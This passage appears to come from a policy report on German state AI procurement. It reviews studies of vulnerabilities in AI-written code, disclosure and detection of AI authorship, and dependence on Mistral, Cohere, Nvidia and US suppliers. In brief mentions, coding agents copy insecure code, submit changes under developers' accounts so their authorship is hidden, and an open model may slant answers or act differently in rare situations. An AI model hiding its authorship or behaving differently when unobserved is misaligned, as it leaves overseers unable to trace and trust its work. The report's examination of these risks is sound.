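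Five of the six models wrote working code in about 90% of the tasks. The most secure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in 25.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one.

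The models' success rate varied widely with the type of weakness. They succeeded in 34.3% of the attempts that involved memory safety, 18.3% of those that involved access control, which includes mistakes like the missing check in the grant program, and 0.7% of those where the program could reveal information to the wrong people. The code shows that a piece of memory has a limited size, but a model can't tell which official may open which file unless someone writes the rule down.

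Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and did not give the tasks to human programmers. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was among the models compared. It ranked only in the middle, however.

Another test from the same month had much better results. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the agent Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of its attempts at 48 tasks. An instruction to write secure code raised this only to 87.9%. The models differ, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap between 25% and 87%. A ministry can't tell from either figure how much of its own software is vulnerable.

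*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) examines where some of the flaws come from. The researchers removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it had a vulnerability. The agents got the same instructions in both.

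GPT-5.6 Sol filled the gap securely in 91% of its attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was not. Across five models, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the closest in these studies to the models in use in December 2026, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated existing ones, and the difference was only 7.8 points. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code reduced the effect in most cases but did not remove it.

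Twenty tasks is a small sample, but the result matters for public authorities because they often run old systems. An agent that extends such a system may copy a mistake that a person made fifteen years ago. A label on the new code would not lead a reviewer to the original mistake, which is just as dangerous.

### Where reviewers should look

If AI-generated code is riskier, a disclosure duty would let reviewers check that code first. The rates that Improta and colleagues found for Python give an idea of how much this might help.

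Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, half of them AI-generated, and reviewers have time to read 5,000. If 5.55% of the human-written functions and 8.02% of the AI-generated ones are vulnerable, reviewers who chose functions at random would read about 339 vulnerable ones. If the AI-generated functions were labeled, reviewers could read only those and would read 401 vulnerable ones, or 18% more.

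But the advantage shrinks as AI writes more of the code. According to Sun and colleagues, Google reports that AI agents generate 75% of its new code, and 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers in a 2026 survey used such agents every day at work. If AI had written 75% of the code in the example, reviewers who followed the labels would review 8% more vulnerable functions than if they chose at random, and the gain would fall to 3% if AI had written 90%. Labels would narrow the search more in an old system that programmers had only recently begun to extend with AI, but its version history already shows which code is new.

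Reviewers can start with logins, access rights and file uploads, where a mistake does the most damage, and they don't need a label to find these parts. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, success rates varied far more between types of weakness than between the best and worst models. For a program in C, labels could mislead reviewers, since human-written code had more of the most serious findings in that language.

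A ministry would probably benefit more from knowing which parts of a program nobody has read. A supplier could record this during its normal reviews. No study cited here tests a rule requiring such records, and some suppliers would presumably claim to have reviewed code they had only glanced at.

### Tracing one model's mistakes

Models have different weaknesses. In one task set by Wu and colleagues, the Chinese model Kimi K3 rebuilt a function for importing files. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but read the files in a way that let an attacker hide harmful instructions in them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe method. All six models produced secure solutions for only 19 of the 450 tasks, while at least one model did so for 198.

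If the BSI discovered that a certain model often makes such a mistake, it could warn every authority whose software contains code from that model. Suppliers would have to name the model and its version, because a label that said only "written with AI" would apply to too many programs. An authority that has the source code could also search it for the unsafe method, and would then find the same kind of mistake in code written by people. The label is most valuable for closed products, because their buyers can't search the code, but the makers of these products would probably resist a duty to disclose more than other suppliers would.

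There is some evidence that vulnerabilities can be traced to AI tools. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* linked 78 published vulnerabilities to such tools between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. The researchers start from the fix for a flaw, find the change that introduced it and check whether that change carries an AI tool's signature. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six such cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The increase could be due to more use of AI, more signatures or better searching.

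The method depends on voluntary labels, and many tools leave none. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million software projects for traces of coding agents. They found 850,157 changes by Claude Code, but searching only for Claude Code's user account would have found just 3.3% of them. Most of the others had a note in their descriptions. The coding tool Cursor left configuration files in 28,909 projects but no trace in the records of individual changes. A list of vulnerabilities by tool can therefore make tools look more dangerous because they label their changes more consistently.

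Khosravani and Mockus's figures also suggest that it would help if every tool automatically recorded its name and version with each change. Suppliers would have little extra work, and a buyer could ask for the records. The makers of the tools would have to agree on a common format, which a German purchasing clause could encourage but would be unlikely to bring about alone.

### Licences

A label could also point lawyers to passages that a model may have copied. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 reproduced existing project code word for word more often than the other five models. The tasks made this more likely, since most involved rebuilding parts of published software.

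Labelling code as AI-generated would show only that it may have been copied. Programs that compare a supplier's code with published open-source code can find the copied passage and often its licence. They also detect code that programmers copied by hand. Labels would help more where a ministry needs exclusive rights, because they would show which parts might have no copyright protection. Neither benefit would make the software more secure, but a buyer may still want the labels.

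### Mixed authorship and missing proof

If a model writes a 40-line function, a programmer changes ten of the lines, and another model later reorganises the result, it is hard to say who wrote the function. Mao and colleagues, who had the full history of the projects they studied, consider it difficult, if not impossible, to accurately separate purely AI-generated code in complex real projects. A legal definition could set a threshold, such as more than half of the lines, but suppliers would then have to count lines to produce a figure of little practical use.

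A simpler disclosure duty would cover the whole program, but a cautious supplier would meet it by stating that any part may contain AI-generated code. That would be true, but reviewers would learn almost nothing from it. To get more useful information, the ministry would have to ask narrower questions, such as which models the supplier used and for which components.

The ministry could not check the answers by examining the code. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested two specialised detectors. They classified almost every sample as AI-generated and were right half the time, no better than chance. General-purpose language models did better, but their reliability depended on which model had written the code and how the researchers phrased the question. In *AICD Bench* (2026), which uses two million samples from 77 models, detectors did particularly badly on code that people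 and AI had written together. *Droid* (2025) found most existing detectors almost useless against models trained to imitate human code.

One study seems to contradict this. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), software identified which of five agents had submitted a change, scoring 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But it only had to choose among those five, and it could use the agents' descriptions of the changes as well as the code. A ministry that receives a finished program often has no such descriptions. The account name doesn't reliably show whether an agent wrote the code either, because *AgenTag* (2026) points out that agents can submit changes through a developer's account.

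A disclosure duty can still have some effect without a detector. A contract could give the ministry the right to inspect the supplier's version history and AI usage records, and a supplier that lied would risk a claim for damages. Enforcing this is expensive, so it makes most sense for a small number of sensitive programs.

Some opponents of a duty to disclose AI-generated code say that testing should not depend on who wrote the code. The findings of Sun and colleagues support them, since testers who concentrated on new AI code would miss the old human code that agents copy from. But Improta and colleagues note that existing tests and review habits come from experience with human mistakes, so they may miss mistakes typical of AI. Testers should therefore adapt their methods, but if most new code involves AI, they can use the new methods on all code.

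### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects have more experience with disclosure than governments do, because they accept code from strangers. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 60 of 118 AI policies (51%) required contributors to disclose AI assistance, mainly to help the volunteers who review the code. A later survey, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), found that 137 policies (48.8%) required disclosure, 4.6% explicitly made it optional, and the rest gave no guidance.

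These rules are usually less demanding than a duty to mark AI-generated parts. The search engine project Meilisearch requires contributors to disclose the use of AI tools but does not specify how. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, asks for a note in the description of the change. Only one policy in the survey appears to have called for contributors to identify the AI-generated code itself, and only one called for the disclosure to be in a comment in the code. A note on each change is easy to write, and the reviewer sees it before accepting the code.

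The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went further by requiring contributors to name the AI model they used. The project recently dropped that part of its policy to avoid "free advertising" for software companies. Although the reason was unrelated to security, the change makes it harder to trace a particular model's mistakes in one of the world's most widely used programs.

Other projects rely on contributors to take responsibility for their code. Under the rules of Docusaurus, a website tool, contributors answer for their code whether they or an AI wrote it, which is close to the German government's position. The database project ClickHouse explicitly does not require disclosure. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A ban has the same enforcement problem as a disclosure requirement,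 and it gives dishonest contributors a stronger reason to hide their use of AI.

Both surveys examine the projects' rules, so they do not show whether projects that require disclosure have fewer vulnerabilities. Comparing them would be difficult, because a project that writes a careful AI policy probably also reviews its code carefully.

### What other governments ask

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause on AI. Contractors would have 30 days from the award to name every AI system they use to perform the contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). They would also have to use "American AI systems".

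The draft is meant for contracts that provide AI capabilities, but another law firm, Jenner & Block, warned that its wording could also cover contractors that only use AI in their work. A company that programs with a coding assistant might then have to name the assistant. It would not have to mark the code the assistant wrote, so the clause would help trace a model's mistakes but would not show reviewers which parts of a program to check.

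In March 2025, Australia published model clauses for services in which the seller may use AI (AGS, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses*, 2025). The clauses are optional (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, *New model clauses for AI*, 2025). Britain's guidance, *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (UK Government, 2023), is an information note for central government bodies. Germany's lack of a standard disclosure duty is therefore not unusual, although Australia at least has wording ready for an authority that wants to regulate the matter.

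### Checking the product instead

Other measures apply to the finished product, whoever wrote it.

| Measure | What it can reveal that a label can't | What a label could add |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | Whether the program contains a component with a known flaw | Which of the supplier's own code came from a model |
| Independent code review | The flaw itself, in old and new code | Which other programs to check for the same model's mistakes |
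| Cyber Resilience Act | That attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product | Which tools the supplier used, before anyone discovers a flaw |

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. Modern programs contain many ready-made parts from other developers. When researchers discovered a serious flaw in the widely used component Log4j in 2021, many organisations did not know which of their programs contained it. With up-to-date lists, they could have searched for it by name and version. A list can also reveal a malicious package that a programmer installed because an AI model suggested its invented name. But it does not cover mistakes in the code that the supplier or its AI model wrote for the program, such as a missing access check.

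Independent review can find those mistakes, and AI can make it cheaper. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. All the code in that test was vulnerable, so the test did not measure how many false alarms the agents would raise in a normal program. A ministry could require a separate security check of all code, ideally with a different model from the one that wrote it, since models have different weaknesses.

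The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Its first major duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, organisations that support open-source software for commercial use must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing it.

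A manufacturer that learns of such an attack has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It must send a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users, so a ministry should hear about an attack on a product it uses even if the ministry itself has not yet been attacked. The manufacturer does not have to report whether the faulty code was AI-generated, and by then fixing the code is much more urgent than finding out.

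Most of the other duties apply from December 2027, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. They will also have to keep a bill of materials that covers at least the main components. The act does not require them to give customers this list, so a ministry that wants it should ask for it in the contract.

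The act covers products on the market, so it generally doesn't apply to programs that ITZBund writes for its own use. It also exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence. When authorities buy software, however, member states will have to ensure that procurement takes the act's security requirements into account, including the manufacturer's ability to deal with vulnerabilities. German authorities could use their tenders now to ask every bidder for a software bill of materials, an independent security review and a commitment to repair flaws quickly.

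## Which AI models the state will run, and how independent it will be

The federal AI cloud has German operators, but an AI application also needs chips, a model and maintained software. The state is independent only if it can replace each of these. The cloud contract specifies who runs the data centres but leaves the choice of models open. The government's best-known attempt to find a model supplier, a partnership with the French company Mistral, had produced no binding contract by December 2026.

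### Five layers

If an official asks KIPITZ, the federal AI portal, to summarise a report, the portal passes the text to a language model. The model runs on a software platform, which uses processors in a data centre. The summary depends on all five layers, which come from different suppliers.

| Layer | Supplier in the federal plans | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Telekom with T-Systems, STACKIT with SVA | German companies |
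| Chips | No named supplier, but the tender's minimum standard is an Nvidia technology | United States, and Taiwan for production |
| Platform | SAP with T-Systems, Codesphere with SVA | German companies and the makers of any components they use |
| Model | Open-source models in KIPITZ, otherwise not fixed by the contract | The developer of each model |
| Application | ITZBund for KIPITZ, BMDS for its own AI software | Mainly the state itself |

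The data centres come closest to the promised sovereignty. KIPITZ will run on Telekom's infrastructure, according to Langkamp in *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government*, an announcement by Deutsche Telekom. In it, digital minister Wildberger speaks of "infrastructure that we control ourselves". Outsiders can check where a data centre is and who owns the company that runs it. But Telekom names no chip maker and no model, so they can't check the minister's claim for chips and models, where foreign suppliers matter most.

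The chips will most likely come from Nvidia, which designs them in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan. If the US government stopped exports, the chips already in German data centres would keep working, but the operators would eventually run short of spare parts and could not buy the next generation.

SAP and Codesphere are German, so a foreign government can't easily order them to stop providing their services. But an authority can still become dependent on a German supplier. If it builds an application around functions that only SAP's platform offers, it will have to rewrite part of the application before moving to SVA's platform.

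The developer of a closed model can end the service within minutes, while an authority with its own copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep using it. The authority still relies on the developer for new versions, and without one its model may be well behind others after a year.

KIPITZ is therefore less exposed than a portal that sends every question to a US company. The rest of the administration's exposure is harder to judge. When Die Linke asked where federal bodies used AI, heise online reported, BMDS replied with tables and references to databases but refused to give overall figures.

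The state has most control over the applications, but they may still not work well. Wildberger is convinced that Spark Workflow, the ministry's own AI software, will speed up administrative procedures considerably. In an interview for Menhard's *Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen* ("Those are assumptions that are hard to prove", 2026), the digital expert Stefan Kaufmann says that many questions are still open and that the minister doesn't answer them either.

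### The letter of intent with Mistral and SAP

In November 2025, Germany and France announced plans to partner with Mistral and SAP. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), the joint press release, describes plans to build AI into ERP (enterprise resource planning) software, which organisations use to manage their accounts, purchases and staff. The companies would also automate financial tasks such as sorting invoices, develop AI agents for officials and citizens, and set up joint laboratories and training. One type of agent would check whether a citizen qualifies for a service and help with the form.

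The four parties planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 that would settle governance, scope and financing. Until then, they had only a letter of intent, which records what the parties want to negotiate and normally does not oblige anyone to buy anything. Authorities were to introduce selected applications between 2026 and 2030.

No agreement was reached by mid-2026. The magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the delay in late September, and on 9 October the newspaper *Die Welt* reported that the government had confirmed its withdrawal. Both reports are cited in 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), an article by China's state-run *Global Times*. According to this article, a government spokesperson said that the government had no current plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the project further on their own. *Die Welt* concluded that the government had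 shelved the framework agreement. The technology site Hardwareluxx ran Gerke's report under the headline *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* ("Framework contract off the table").

BMDS contradicted such reports within days. The ministry said that the cooperation was continuing unchanged and that the government still relied on European AI, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (14 October 2026). The two accounts could both be true, because there was no contract to cancel and the ministry could keep talking to Mistral without planning to buy anything from it.

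The AfD then asked the government about a possible withdrawal, as the Bundestag's *KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP thematisiert* reports. In its answer, which the Bundestag reported on 3 December, the government said that it had never concluded a binding agreement with the two companies and that the letter of intent served only to explore closer cooperation. The partnership had therefore missed its own deadline by about five months. It is still unclear whether the government has given up on an agreement or postponed it.

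In October, neither the government nor Mistral explained what had gone wrong. Press reports suggested that a rival supplier had become more attractive, or that the government doubted the quality of Mistral's models. Christian Kroll, who runs the Berlin search engine Ecosia, had switched from OpenAI to Mistral a few months earlier. He was already leaving because he considered Mistral's available models a year behind the competition. Mistral released a new model, Large 4, on 6 October. It did well on some tasks but remained behind the best US and Chinese models overall.

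A year's delay matters more for some government tasks than others. A model from last year can probably summarise a letter well enough, but an authority that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs one of the best models available.

Kroll turned to open models, including China's Qwen, Kimi and GLM. A German authority could run these on German servers too, and the Chinese government could not switch them off. But the authority still could not easily rule out that a model gives slanted answers on political subjects or behaves differently in rare situations, because nobody can read such behaviour directly from the model's files.

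The missing agreement doesn't affect the federal AI cloud, in which SAP takes part under a separate contract. SAP and Mistral also have their own alliance, which SAP (2025) said they were expanding at the time of the same Berlin summit. An SAP spokesperson said in October 2026 that the companies' relationship had not changed. Authorities could still get Mistral's models inside SAP products, even if the state never signs a contract with Mistral.

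Mistral also depends partly on foreign money. South Korea's Samsung led its €3 billion funding round in September 2026, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*. This dependence is weaker than relying on a US cloud provider, because an investor can influence a company's plans but does not normally bring it under another country's laws.

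### One euro for Cohere

The rival supplier was Cohere, a Canadian AI company that agreed in April 2026 to buy Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, as Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters. Many had first seen Aleph Alpha as Germany's answer to OpenAI, but Mukherjee and Ersen note that it had abandoned large language models to focus on specialised applications for businesses. In October, however, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

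In late November, BMDS confirmed a *Spiegel* report that the federal government planned to take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. The finance ministry had approved the plan, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026), an article based on material from the news agency dpa. One euro buys practically no ordinary votes in a company that raises hundreds of millions of dollars at a time, so the stake matters only for its special rights.

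BMDS describes these rights as "concrete governance guarantees" that protect digital sovereignty. Cohere commits to making Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. These commitments are mainly economic policy goals. They may keep engineers in Heidelberg, but they are not the same as a right to Cohere's model files or a guaranteed supply in a crisis.

The most important right might be a veto over a sale of the company. If the German government could not block a sale, a US company could buy Cohere, a supplier that Germany chose partly for its independence from the United States. The ministry's public description leaves open whether the government has such a veto. Publishing at least an outline of the terms would let parliament judge what the government got for its euro.

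The rights had probably been part of the merger plans for some time. On 16 September, ten weeks before the stake became public, Cohere (2026) advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". The German and Canadian governments had also laid the political groundwork in February, when they signed a joint declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

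The stake thus broadens sovereignty from European control to a choice of trusted partners. Cohere designs its technology to work without the large US data centre operators, which would remove one dependence but probably not the need for US chips. The companies also have a commercial interest in a broad definition of sovereignty. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* cites a McKinsey forecast that sovereign AI will account for nearly $600 billion of a market worth more than $1 trillion a year.

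The German company Schwarz Group owns STACKIT, which supplies SVA's part of the federal AI cloud, and has promised to invest $600 million in Cohere. An authority that ran Cohere's models on STACKIT's infrastructure would rely on Schwarz Group for the servers and on a company in which Schwarz Group is a major investor for the model. So far, nothing obliges an authority to use Cohere's models. The government is considering a larger stake, which would make it both an investor in Cohere and a possible customer.

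### Nvidia and Google

On 19 October, the economics and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for German industry. It concerns "physical AI", which usually means AI for robots and other machines. BMDS did not sign the declaration, which does not supply models to the administration. According to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026), which relies partly on Nvidia's account, the public announcements gave no budget or timetable.

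The government separately described plans for open industrial models based on Nvidia's Nemotron and Cosmos. A factory using such a model would depend on Nvidia for both the chips and the base model. If relations with the United States worsened, the factory could keep the open model files but would need another source of new versions. The declaration is non-binding for now, like the letter of intent with Mistral.

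In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), the digital-rights advocate Markus Beckedahl writes that Germany's foreign, domestic and military intelligence services will share secrets through Google's cloud software, as the armed forces already do. He cites no ministry, contract or statement from Google for the plan, so it is much less certain than the Nvidia declaration. A parliamentary inquiry might not settle this, because the government often refuses to publicly answer questions about the intelligence services.

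If the plan exists, Beckedahl thinks the main danger is losing updates rather than Google employees reading the files, since he accepts that the services would run the software under their own control. A US order to stop updates would leave the software running the next day, but newly discovered flaws would go unpatched. Attackers now take about eight days on average to exploit a new flaw, so the services could be in trouble within weeks. A network without an internet connection would be harder to attack, but not immune.

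### The dispute over closer ties

More broadly, Beckedahl criticises the government for trying to become independent by becoming more dependent. As he describes its reasoning, Germany will be safe if US companies build so many data centres there that the two countries are too closely linked for anything to happen. This argument has some merit, since a US company with large investments in Germany would lobby against a cut-off. But in June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models unavailable even though this harmed a US company's business.

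The controls ended in late June, according to Beckedahl, so they probably do not explain why the BSI had still not tested Mythos by October. He sees a recurring pattern of shock, relief and renewed dependence. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, similarly warns in *Mistral-Chef* (Löw, 2026) that European companies could lose access to the best US models if governments treat AI as a weapon of war. Mensch sells an alternative to those models, but the June controls show that the danger is real.

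Beckedahl writes that the federal government spends more than €700 million a year on software licences, including almost half a billion euros on Microsoft's. The government reported about €602.5 million for 2025, so he may be counting other bodies or another year. If his Microsoft figure is right, one company received about four-fifths of the total the government reported. A breakdown by supplier would show whether it is right.

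He also says that the government invests only low tens of millions of euros in alternatives, though it is unclear which projects he includes. Even if the state spent up to the federal AI cloud's ceiling, its average annual spending there would be only about an eighth of what he says Microsoft receives. He proposes that the state use its buying power to order reliably from European and open-source suppliers so that they can improve their products. The difficulty, as the Mistral case shows, is that the government would have to commit money before these products are as good as competing ones, and accept that some never will be.

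The government's position is clear from other statements, though it has not answered Beckedahl point by point. In a speech after the ministry's first year, published by the Bundesregierung, Wildberger says that Germany watched others lead major technological changes for 30 years and that AI may be its last chance to catch up. *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* (Menzel, 2026) reports that the federal AI task force's roadmap calls for more computing power, capable models and wide use of AI. European models come later in this plan. In July, the government hoped that they would reduce dependence on the United States and China in the long run, according to *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026).

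This is a reasonable order of priorities if the state can still change suppliers later. 环球网 cites a Bitkom survey of 603 German companies in which most of the AI models in use came from US suppliers, so refusing them all would mean the state gives up tools that much of the economy already relies on. But every new application makes a later change more expensive, and "in the long run" doesn't specify a date that anyone can check.

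Wildberger has done little to reassure the critics. At the Digital Summit in November, he placed people who stress the risks of AI in "Team No" and himself in "Team Yes", according to *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026). Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, welcomed political leadership on AI but said the summit's discussion of the subject had very little substance.

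### How far contracts can protect the state

The government also argues that it keeps control through contracts. The exit procedure and the second supplier in the federal AI cloud help against high prices, poor service or insolvency, but much less against a foreign government. If a US supplier stops a service on Washington's orders, a German ministry may be able to claim damages, but it won't get the service back. Files on German servers, a second supplier and staff who know how to switch would help more.

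A contract also works only if the buyer knows what the supplier is doing. Telekom is to build the Deutschland-App, which Wildberger wants to use to speed up the digitalisation of public services. Menhard (2026), in *Vieles unklar bei der Deutschland-App*, reports that the government's answer to a minor inquiry shows it has no overview of exactly what Telekom does on the project. The same may not be true of the AI cloud, which is a separate project, but Telekom is a major supplier there too. Parliament could ask BMDS which models run on the platform, where their files are and when an authority last tested a move to the other supplier.
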